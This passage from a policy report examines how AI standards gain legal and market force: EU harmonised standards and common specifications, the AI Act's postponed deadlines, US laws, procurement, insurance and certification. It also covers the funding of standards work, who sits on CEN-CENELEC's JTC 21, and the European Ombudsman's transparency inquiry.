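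The presumption also does not protect a company from claims by its customers. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between an Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, and a supplier whose crushed rock had swollen under a youth centre. The court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, but that the presumption did not determine whether the rock was good enough under the sales contract. A hospital could likewise sue over a chest-scan system that met every cited standard but missed more urgent scans than the contract allowed.

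For some products, following standards also lets the provider avoid an outside assessment. Under Article 43 of the Act, a provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess its own product only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must assess it. This gives providers a strong reason to use standards, but a weak standard would do more damage here because no outsider would check the product before sale.

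Nobody can yet tell how much the presumption of conformity changes what AI companies do. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists one cited standard, EN 18286, and the first high-risk duties are a year away. It also notes that developers of general-purpose models get no presumption from following the Code of Practice.

### When common specifications can fill the gap

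The Commission can adopt common specifications itself if standards are missing. The European Commission's *Article 41* sets two conditions. First, the Commission must have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, dealt inadequately with fundamental rights or delivered something that didn't match the request. Second, the Official Journal must not have cited a standard covering the requirements, and the Commission must not expect it to cite one within a reasonable period.

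The first condition is already met for robustness. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the robustness standard has also missed the deadline in the amended request, whether that was 31 August 2025, as the Parliament's briefing and Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023, since updated) report, or August 2026, as other accounts do. The second condition is more open to argument because the Act doesn't define a "reasonable period". The Commission could say that a standard without a draft is far from citation, or that the committee should have the extra time that legislators have just given companies.

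To adopt common specifications, the Commission would have to inform a committee of member states, consult the Act's advisory forum and put its text to a vote of national representatives. Providers that followed the specifications would get the same presumption as with a standard. Those that didn't would have to justify that their own solution was at least as good, so the specifications are not strictly mandatory. MLex's undated report *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* describes them as mandatory and says the Commission was not considering using them at the time.

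Under a recital in the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), an online copy of the law, the Commission should consider whether a delay is due to technical complexity before turning to common specifications. Complexity is a sensible reason to hold back where nobody knows how to write the test. Officials couldn't produce a sound measure of robustness for every kind of AI just because a committee had failed to. But some of the missing material is simpler, such as what a log must contain, and a Commission text on those points could help companies prepare.

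Common specifications would also be temporary. When the Official Journal cites a standard on the same requirement, the Commission must repeal the matching part of its specification. The chest-scan company might then have to reorganise its evidence. Common specifications also would not have helped with the first standard to arrive, because Article 41 covers the requirements for systems and the obligations for general-purpose models, but not quality management.

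### How late standards moved the law

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring and credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including the chest-scan system, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

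Besides late standards, the Regulation cites a lack of guidance and common specifications, and the slow appointment of national authorities, as reasons for changing the date. It concludes that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. For example, a company that had guessed at the requirements might have relabelled 40,000 scans and then found that the standard required something else.

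On this view, the delay gives companies time they need. Pouget and colleagues suggest that standards should ideally be available about a year before the duties apply. For duties that apply in December 2027, that means now, but only the quality management standard is ready. Even with the postponement, most providers will have less than the suggested year.

The other view is that postponing the law rewards lateness. If compliance costs a provider €25,000 a month (an invented figure), a 16-month delay saves it €400,000, which it could spend on attending standards committee meetings. According to Pouget and colleagues, the standards bodies faced no automatic penalty for missing the deadline. The EU had already postponed its cybersecurity rules for radio equipment from August 2024 to August 2025 while the standards for those rules were unfinished.

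Inexperienced drafters and an early request would have slowed the work even without deliberate delay. A company also has less reason to stall when it bears the whole burden and its competitors share the benefit. But the working groups' discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't rule out deliberate delay, and companies that saw the date move once may expect it to move again.

The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would have made this problem worse. The duties would have started only after a decision that enough standards or other support existed, with the dates in 2027 and 2028 as the latest possible start. Until then, each month of delay in the committee could have given companies another month before the duties applied. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which was better. Those dates would be more credible if the Commission also began preparing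 common specifications for the simpler subjects now, and dropped them if the standards arrived.

The grace period can also discourage providers from improving their systems. A provider that lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. The Act has a separate rule for systems that public authorities use, which may cover some hospitals. Where that rule doesn't apply, the chest-scan company could put off compliance by leaving its model unchanged, even when retraining would help it find more collapsed lungs.

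Companies covered by both the AI Act and a product law, such as the chest-scan company, might eventually be able to use the same tests for both, because the Regulation requires the Commission to request standards that support both laws. But those standards are to build on the cited AI Act standards, most of which don't exist yet. A high-risk system already counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, without using the AI standards, if it meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. That doesn't help the chest-scan company, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

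### US federal policy and state laws

The United States has no general equivalent of citation in the Official Journal. Instead, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies in their own work unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard must explain why. The Act binds agencies, so it affects a company only when an agency buys from it or regulates it.

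The Food and Drug Administration, for example, keeps a list of medical device standards that it recognises, including a guide to applying ISO 14971, the device risk management standard, to machine learning. A manufacturer that declares conformity with a recognised standard may need to submit less supporting data on the subject it covers. The chest-scan company would still have to show the agency how well its product finds urgent scans.

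Some state laws refer to AI standards more directly.

| State law | What it refers to | What the reference does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | National and international standards and industry best practices, without naming any | Large developers must publish how they incorporate them |
| Colorado SB 24-205, as passed in 2024 | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | Sets a benchmark for a company's risk programme and forms part of a legal defence |
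| Texas HB 149 (2025) | NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework | Forms part of a defence for a company whose own review finds a violation |

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and a violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law makes a company's own commitments enforceable but doesn't require it to meet any particular standard, and few standards exist for frontier models.

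SB 53 has clearly led to new documents, such as the compliance framework Anthropic published in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. It is harder to say whether the law changed what developers test, since Anthropic and several others already had safety policies. One could look for tests or safeguards introduced only after the law, but outsiders would need to know what the companies were doing before.

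Colorado's original law gave companies a clearer reason to adopt a standard. A company that found and fixed a violation could defend itself by showing that it otherwise followed the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something equivalent. But in August 2025 the legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, after businesses objected and while legislators still disagreed about its content. Before paying for a certificate in order to use this defence, a company would need to check that the version now in force still includes it.

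In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A company deciding whether to spend a year on certification may reasonably wait to see which laws last. If it waits, the laws have failed as an incentive to get certified, even if the courts later uphold all of them.

Bills in Congress have taken two approaches to outside evaluation of AI systems. The VET AI Act, which senators introduced in 2024, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for checking AI systems and set up a committee to recommend qualifications for evaluators. This would help buyers recognise a competent evaluator, but it depends on somebody wanting an evaluation. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from September 2025, would instead require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme.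 That requirement would not depend on demand, but the government would have to find enough competent testers itself.

### Purchasing and contracts

A large buyer can make a standard effectively compulsory for its suppliers without a change in the law. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and stop using systems that don't comply. A companion memo covers how agencies buy AI. Neither memo requires suppliers to hold an ISO/IEC certificate, but agencies need the evidence anyway, so they can ask for standard test reports. Private buyers can go further. Microsoft has begun to ask some suppliers of AI systems for certification to ISO/IEC 42001.

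There is good evidence that this kind of pressure spreads certificates. *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) studied the spread of ISO 9000 quality certificates across 85 countries in the 1990s. It found that governments and foreign multinationals were important drivers, and that certification also spread between countries that traded heavily with each other. Something similar could happen with 42001. The study counted certificates, so it doesn't show whether the certified companies made better products.

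A hospital has the most influence over a supplier just before signing a contract. The contract could require the miss-rate test on the exact version the hospital is buying, set a maximum miss rate, and let the hospital stop paying if the product fails a repeat test. A small hospital may not be able to get these terms alone, but 20 hospitals buying together probably could.

### Insurance and liability

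Insurers can lower premiums for companies that meet a standard, or refuse to cover them until they do. The discount is often the weaker incentive. If the chest-scan company pays €50,000 a year for insurance and certification costs €30,000 a year, a 20 percent discount saves only €10,000, which doesn't cover the certification. If the insurer won't cover an uncertified product and hospitals won't buy an uninsured one, the company has to get certified or leave the market.

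The market for AI insurance is young. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold insurance against underperforming AI models since 2018. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, introduced AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it combines with audits and insurance. Other insurers are moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Insurers that exclude this risk have no reason to care which standard their customers follow.

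The UK government reports 92 percent fewer insurance claims from organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic cybersecurity scheme. Careful organisations are more likely to join, so this figure may overstate how many incidents the scheme prevented. Insurers of AI systems will face the same difficulty in judging a standard's effect, and they have far fewer past claims to learn from.

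Even when no contract mentions a standard, courts use it to help judge how much care was reasonable. But following common practice may not be enough to avoid liability. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that could have warned of a storm, though few tug companies supplied them. If a cheap queue timer would have prevented a patient's injury, the chest-scan company might face the same argument even if no standard required a timer.

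The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume that a product is defective if the injured person shows that it didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. Following a standard doesn't create a presumption that the product isn't defective, but it can help the company argue that.

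### Trade rules

Under World Trade Organization rules, countries must base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. This gives governments a reason to start from an ISO/IEC text, and a regulation that follows one is easier to defend if it is challenged as a barrier to imports. Pouget and colleagues cite these rules as one reason the European bodies usually try to build on international work.

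The rules can change what governments do. In 2002 Peru won a case against the EU, which had allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines" although an international standard allowed others under a qualified name. The EU then amended its regulation. The exception matters more for AI, because it allows the kind of reason the Commission gave for requesting EN 18286 instead of relying on 42001. The rules were also written for goods, so it is less clear how they apply to AI sold as an online service.

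### Who has adopted ISO/IEC 42001, and why

It is easier to give examples of companies adopting 42001 than to count them. Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024, two months before Anthropic got one. Large technology companies have customers who ask for certificates and staff who have been through similar audits, so their early adoption is weak evidence of whether a 30-person medical software company will do the same.

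Even a total count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would be hard to interpret. ISO surveys the number of certificates for its management standards each year, but the result depends on which certifiers report. Its count for ISO 9001, the quality standard, fell from about 1.27 million in 2022 to about 838,000 in 2023, largely because data from China were missing. A similar gap could make 42001 appear to be failing, and filling the gap later could make it appear to be growing rapidly. Calculating an adoption rate would also require the number of organisations that could reasonably use the standard, and there is no agreed way to count them.

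Evidence on why companies decline is indirect too. *Industry Temperature Check* (2022), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, covered obstacles to AI assurance before ISO/IEC had published 42001. It reported that companies lacked people with the right skills and were unsure which standards and methods applied to them. The growing number of standards since then may have made them less sure.

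*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001, an earlier management standard, with similar non-adopters among nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster, but the study found no clear change in the cost of workplace injuries. A company might therefore have a sound business reason to seek a 42001 certificate even if certification did nothing for the people its AI affects.

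### How adoption goes wrong

A company can formally adopt a standard without changing its practices. Research on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, suggests that this happens often enough to matter. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 US facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions faster than others. Aravind and Christmann (2011) then examined how thoroughly certified facilities had implemented the standard. Only those that had implemented it well performed better than uncertified facilities, but the other certified facilities could show buyers the same certificate.

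A hospital could check the chest-scan company's records to see whether it follows its review process. If the monthly reviews of missed scans always find nothing to change, or staff wrote a year of them in the week before the audit, the company isn't really following it. A review that led the company to delay a release or withdraw an update would be better evidence that it does.

Regional differences between standards cause another kind of failure. A company selling in several markets may need ISO/IEC 42001 for one customer, EN 18286 for the AI Act and a separate national standard elsewhere. Much of the evidence will overlap, but the definitions, scopes and deadlines differ. A large company can employ someone to track these differences, while a small one may sell only at home, or maintain three sets of documents and have less time to test the product. The small company can reduce the work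 by listing every requirement once and recording which standards each piece of evidence supports.

Buyers can also misread what a supplier shows them. Amazon's 2024 certificate covered particular services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, so a buyer of a service it didn't cover could not have relied on it. This mistake is easy to make when a purchasing form has only a yes-or-no box for ISO/IEC 42001. A hospital would learn more by requesting the certificate's scope and expiry date, and the latest miss-rate report for the version it is about to install.

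## Paying for the work and deciding who takes part

Producing the hospitals' miss-rate standard could cost more than a million euros, mostly in working hours that never appear in a standards body's budget. Employers, rather than standards bodies, usually pay the experts who write the text, so an organisation that can't spare anyone for three years has little say in what the standard requires.

### What a standard costs

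The amounts below are invented, except for the last, which is the German list price of the risk management draft.

| Cost | Amount | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' time | €720,000 (20 people, 15 days a year for three years, at €800 a day) | Their employers, with some help from public grants |
| Secretariat | €150,000 (half a post for three years) | The national body that runs the committee |
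| Research to validate the test | €300,000 (three laboratories, each with 10,000 scans that two radiologists read at €5 a reading) | Universities, public institutes or companies |
| Test facility | €60,000 a year to store and renew a hidden set of scans | Companies that take the test, or a government |
| Copies of the document | €173.40 each | The reader |

Each expert costs €36,000 over the three years. A large company may earn that back if the standard suits its product, but a patients' association has to raise the same amount and has no product sales to recover it from.

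A committee's secretariat organises meetings, circulates drafts and tracks comments. Danish Standards does this for JTC 21, and ANSI does it for SC 42. National bodies cover the cost of this work from document sales, fees, other services and, in some countries, public money.

The cost of validation is the easiest to avoid, because a committee can publish a test method that only one laboratory has tried. Users then bear the cost, for example when two hospitals get different results for the same product and have to work out why.

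The documents themselves are cheap for a company but expensive for a patient who wants to know what the hospital's software had to pass. DIN sells a PDF of the 73-page risk management draft for €173.40 and the 24-page logging draft for €90.50. Fifteen documents at the average of those two prices would cost about €2,000, compared with the €400,000 a company may spend on labelling scans. DIN usually lets people read drafts free on its website during the comment period, and some national bodies, such as Estonia's, sell the same European standards for much less.

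### Free access to standards with legal effect

Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, holding that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that people's interest in reading them therefore outweighs those commercial interests.

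The ruling covers only standards that are part of EU law. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. The Journal cited EN 18286 in October 2026, so people can now ask the Commission for it. On the Commission's reading, they have no such right to the drafts on risk management or logging. They therefore gain the right only after the public enquiry, when it is too late to influence the text. The right may not extend to other documents that a cited standard refers to.

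CEN and CENELEC leave sales to their national members, so those members would lose income if cited standards were free to read. Suppose a member sells 2,000 copies of a cited standard at €162 before tax and earns €324,000. If 30 percent of the buyers read it free instead, the member loses about €97,000, roughly the cost of one employee. Counting every free reader as a lost sale would overstate the loss, because many would never have bought a copy. Companies may also keep paying for convenience, such as the filters and version comparisons in the subscriptions DIN advertises.

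A standards body that loses income could charge more for a seat on its committees, which would make it even harder for patients' groups to take part. It could also raise the price of standards that the ruling doesn't cover, or ask for public money. ISO and IEC have resisted the change, and in late 2024 they took the Commission to the EU's General Court over the release of harmonised standards that contain their text.

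The Court did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards, so the right to read one may not include the right to republish it. The chest-scan company could read EN 18286 for free but might still need a licence to put a copy on its internal network. Publishing every cited standard on a free public website would go further than the ruling, and somebody would have to replace more of the standards bodies' income.

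### What public money buys

The EU's Single Market Programme set aside about €220 million for standards from 2021 to 2027. This covers every field, and accounting and auditing standards as well, so it says little about the budget for AI. Some of the money goes to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and some to four organisations that represent groups with less money than industry. According to the European Commission, the average yearly grants are:

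| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average yearly grant |
|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

These grants also have to cover many subjects. ETUC's standards work includes hairdressers' gloves, face masks and wind turbines. The Commission's evaluation of the standards system found that EU money mostly offset the four organisations' costs, but that they still struggled with long procedures and the cost of taking part.

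StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project, has paid individual European experts to work on standards for information technology, including AI. Its most recent programme had about €3 million for these grants over three years. A grant is usually a few thousand euros, which might pay for a hospital physicist's travel and some evenings of work, but not a half-time job. The EU and its member states have put more than €200 million into shared facilities where companies can test AI for health care, farming, manufacturing and cities.

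In the United States, Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal year 2026, including money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) puts CAISI's share at $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the current figure at $11.0 million and lists a request to raise it to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. A bill before the House would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that CAISI probably needs close to $100 million.

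CAISI spends much of its effort on testing, but some of the results could go into standards. NIST (2026) describes a CAISI tool that searches for attacks on AI agents and measures the effort needed to find one that works. CAISI built it partly because security benchmarks often overstate how well models resist an attacker who adapts. A committee writing a robustness test needs this kind of research, and few of its members could do it in their spare time. CAISI also has agreements with developers that give it access to some models before release. Another part of NIST runs the Zero Drafts project.

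The UK has paid for information and training on AI standards, and for new assurance methods. Its AI Standards Hub, which opened in 2022, is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory. The Hub keeps a database of AI standards and trains people who want to use them or help write them. In September 2025 the government announced an £11 million fund for innovation in AI assurance. That money could help a company develop a better audit method, but other companies benefit only if the results are public.

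### The case for public funding

Suppose a validated miss-rate test would save each of 20 companies €50,000, because they would no longer have to run a different test for every hospital. The total saving is €1 million and the validation costs €300,000, so the research is well worth doing. But a company that paid for it alone would lose €250,000, while its 19 competitors saved money. If all 20 split the cost, each would pay €15,000 and gain €35,000 overall, though each would gain more if the others paid.

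Companies sometimes solve this problem themselves, as the members of MLCommons have done with their shared benchmark. A company with a large enough share of the market might also pay for the whole test. It would then choose the scans and the metric, and would probably leave out the old portable scanner on which its product does badly. A government might therefore have a reason to pay for a test even when a company is willing to.

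Hospitals and patients benefit too, and they have even less ability to organise. If a better test prevents one serious delay in each of 200 hospitals, no patient can know in advance who will benefit, so no patient will pay for it. This argument applies to most safety research, but it is particularly strong for test methods because a method is useful only if many organisations adopt it.

### Objections to public funding

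Public money can come with political instructions. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that names NIST in more than 25 actions. NIST's list of these actions includes removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Colorado's original AI law used the framework as a benchmark for companies, so a change of government could have changed what a company had to do to defend itself in court. The plan also has NIST evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. That work serves foreign policy, and standards committees in other countries may trust NIST's other tests less because of it.

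Relying on a budget that changes every year is also a risk. For fiscal 2026, the administration proposed cutting NIST's laboratory programmes by $125 million and its standards coordination and special programmes by $21 million from the 2024 level, according to NIST (2025). Congress mostly refused and gave the laboratories $843.9 million, down from $857.2 million the year before. Gates and Szakal report that the administration then requested $729.2 million for the laboratories for 2027, a cut of nearly 14 percent, while asking to more than double CAISI's funding. The House proposed slightly less for the laboratories.

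Even if Congress rejects every proposed cut, a laboratory can't easily promise a five-year study or hire a statistician permanently. The argument for CAISI's expansion may also depend on recent news. At the July hearing, Obernolte cited OpenAI's disclosure, made that week, that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack. Such an incident can raise money quickly, but a validation study also needs money in years without one.

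Public institutes could also crowd out industry. If NIST or a university supplies the tests, companies may send fewer engineers to the committee, which would then lose the people who know how products fail in use. At present, however, the government seems to be shorter of experts than industry is. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same hearing that the government struggles to recruit experts in testing because they can earn more in private companies. CAISI also relies on developers for access to their unreleased models. Public institutes will therefore probably continue to need companies' help.

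The objections seem to apply more to some uses of public money than to public funding itself. They are weakest when a government pays for test data, published code and trials in which several laboratories repeat the same test, because a foreign government or a company that distrusts the funder can check such work. Political direction is harder to detect in a guidance document, where an official can change the emphasis by deleting a paragraph. Multi-year funding would reduce dependence on the funder, though legislatures rarely like to give up control of the yearly budget.

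### Where €300,000 would help most

The same sum could pay for very different things. At the invented prices in the first table, the hospitals could use it in any of these ways:

| Use of the money | What €300,000 buys | What it would fix | What it would not fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for participation | 375 days of experts' time, or about eight people for three years | Patients' groups and small companies can't afford to attend | Nobody knows whether the test works |
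| Measurement research | One validation study in three laboratories | Laboratories get different results, or the score doesn't predict harm | Only large companies are present when the committee sets the limit |
| A shared test facility | Five years of a hidden set of scans | Small companies can't afford a test, and developers train towards public ones | The committee has chosen the wrong thing to measure |

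The best choice depends on what is delaying the standard. JTC 21's working group on accuracy and robustness appealed for specialists, so grants for participation might help it. Grants would help less with explainability, where some clauses have to wait for research.

A test facility should usually come last, because it is wasteful to store and renew scans for a test that the committee may still rewrite. The facility also needs money for as long as people use the standard. If the money runs out after two years, companies will train on the old scans and the scores will gradually lose their meaning. The facility could charge companies for each test, but the fee has to be low enough for small companies, and relying on fees gives the facility some reason to please the companies it tests.

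For the chest-scan standard, it probably makes sense to fund a validation study first, with a small part of the money set aside for two or three people from patients' groups. They would need to join before the study starts, because once the laboratories have labelled 10,000 scans each, it is expensive to fix a definition of "urgent" that leaves out a condition patients care about.

### Who sits on JTC 21

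There is no public list of JTC 21's experts and their employers. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 participants. Of these, 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies (Kroet, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, 2025). Academics made up 16 percent and civil society 9 percent, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's questions to the European Commission (2025).

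The 143 people counted were probably less than half of the committee, since ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a total of more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. Fifty-five percent of the 143, or about 79 people, work for companies. If the committee has 300 experts, the corporate share could range from 26 percent, if none of the other 157 work for companies, to 79 percent, if they all do. Neither extreme is likely, but the count alone doesn't show that companies have a majority.

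JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent the experts a questionnaire in March 2025. The European Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. This seems to contradict the campaigners' count, but the two surveys may have covered different people or categorised them differently. A self-employed consultant who advises technology companies could count as a "consultancy" in one survey and an "independent" in the other. The Commission gave no response rate, and the full results are on a CEN-CENELEC platform that outsiders can't open.

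For *European AI Standards* (March 2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 organisations about the standards for the AI Act. They found that large companies, including American technology firms and consultancies, had the most influence on the committees, while smaller companies and civil society lacked the money and staff to take part. Interviewees who say they lack resources may have an interest in getting more, and 23 interviews can't show how common the problem is. But the explanation fits the costs, because if each expert costs €36,000, a company with 50,000 employees can afford to send several, while a start-up may not be able to afford any.

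Counting members also doesn't show how much influence each one has. A member who attends every meeting and drafts replacement text has more effect than one who only joins the mailing list. A multinational can join the national committees of several countries and argue for the same change in each. None of the published figures measures how many proposals came from companies or how many of those the committee accepted. Outsiders could work this out if the committee published its comments and listed the type of organisation that made each one.

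### A voice without a vote

EU law gives the four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers a special role in CEN and CENELEC. According to CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of slides for committee officers, these organisations can join any technical committee as observers and any working group as experts, and can comment on drafts during the enquiry and the final vote. They can also submit a formal opinion, favourable or unfavourable, which voters see while the ballot is open but which doesn't count as a vote.

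In the same slides, the trade union confederation ETUC says it rarely uses the opinion, which it calls "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". It welcomes the automatic right to take part, which it doesn't have at ISO. Its main complaint is that standards work is "pay to play", because companies can earn a return from the standards they help to write and unions can't. To influence the votes, ETUC would have to persuade the 34 national bodies, and it doesn't have enough experts to send one to each. It has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for standards in all fields, and 14 to 17 experts on technical committees. Before joining a committee, it asks whether it can afford to stay for several years.

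These organisations do have some influence. SBS convenes the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, although a convenor has to stay neutral. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. Civil society can also join through national delegations. ETUC reports that SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, has done so. A good argument can change a draft in a working group, where nobody counts votes, but it helps much less later if the countries want to approve the text and the unions don't.

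### What companies contribute

The European Commission defends a central role for industry because, it argues, the standards need highly technical expertise and companies will be their main users. This argument is strong for many of the standards' clauses. The chest-scan company's engineers know which scanners produce odd files and which software changes alter the scores. A committee without them might write a test that no laboratory could run.

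The argument is weaker for clauses about how much harm is acceptable, a question on which engineers have no special expertise. The risk management draft lets companies set their own limits, and they have an obvious interest in keeping that freedom. The public can't tell how far that interest affected the draft, because the working group's minutes are confidential.

Supporters of the present system also point out that national bodies vote, not companies. EN 18286 failed its first enquiry, so the votes are more than a formality. However, each national body forms its position in a mirror committee, where the same costs apply. If a country's mirror committee has eight company experts and one consumer representative, its vote may reflect the companies' view. Public authorities could change this by sending their own experts. A hospital regulator, for example, would have technical knowledge but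 no product to sell. The Commission says it has repeatedly encouraged public authorities to take part.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The campaign group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the working groups' minutes, make consultants disclose their clients and ensure a better balance of interests. It suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

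The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings, which require the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

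In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after drafting, though not in writing the technical content. It rejected the comparison with expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The same rule in JTC 21 would exclude companies that provide AI systems. The Commission also said that publishing the committee's membership or documents could affect CEN-CENELEC's business model. The platform the committee uses shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

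The Commission is right that a ban on conflicts of interest would remove much of the committee's expertise, but experts can disclose who employs them and still take part. The commercial argument is stronger for drafts, which might reduce sales of the final standard if leaked, than for a list of employers, which would hardly stop anyone from buying it. Privacy is a more serious concern, and the Commission had cited it earlier as a reason not to share minutes and participant lists widely. The committee could address much of this concern by publishing the number of experts from each type of organisation, without names.

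It is unclear whether the public already has a legal right to any of this, and only a court can settle the question. In a letter of 30 April, published in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho noted that the 2024 ruling covered finished standards and that the Court had not considered whether the same public interest applies to minutes and lists of participants. The Commission says it doesn't, because such documents never become part of EU law. The opposing view is that people can't properly judge a rule about fundamental rights without knowing who wrote it.

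Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, would review the substance of each standard before approving it, and was working to increase civil society's participation. The finding concerns the Commission's conduct and doesn't establish that the committee's membership is balanced.

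Anjinho also suggested that the Commission use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent. The European Ombudsman announced these suggestions on 27 November. An Ombudsman can't force an institution to comply, and the suggestions came after JTC 21 had finished much of the drafting. The Commission does have some leverage over CEN and CENELEC, since it gives them grants and writes the requests for standards. The current request requires them to report every six months on how they have helped different groups to take part. The Commission could ask for those reports to include the number of experts from each type of organisation in every working group, and then publish them. Hospitals and patients could then see which types of organisation had experts in the group that left providers to set the limit on acceptable risk.
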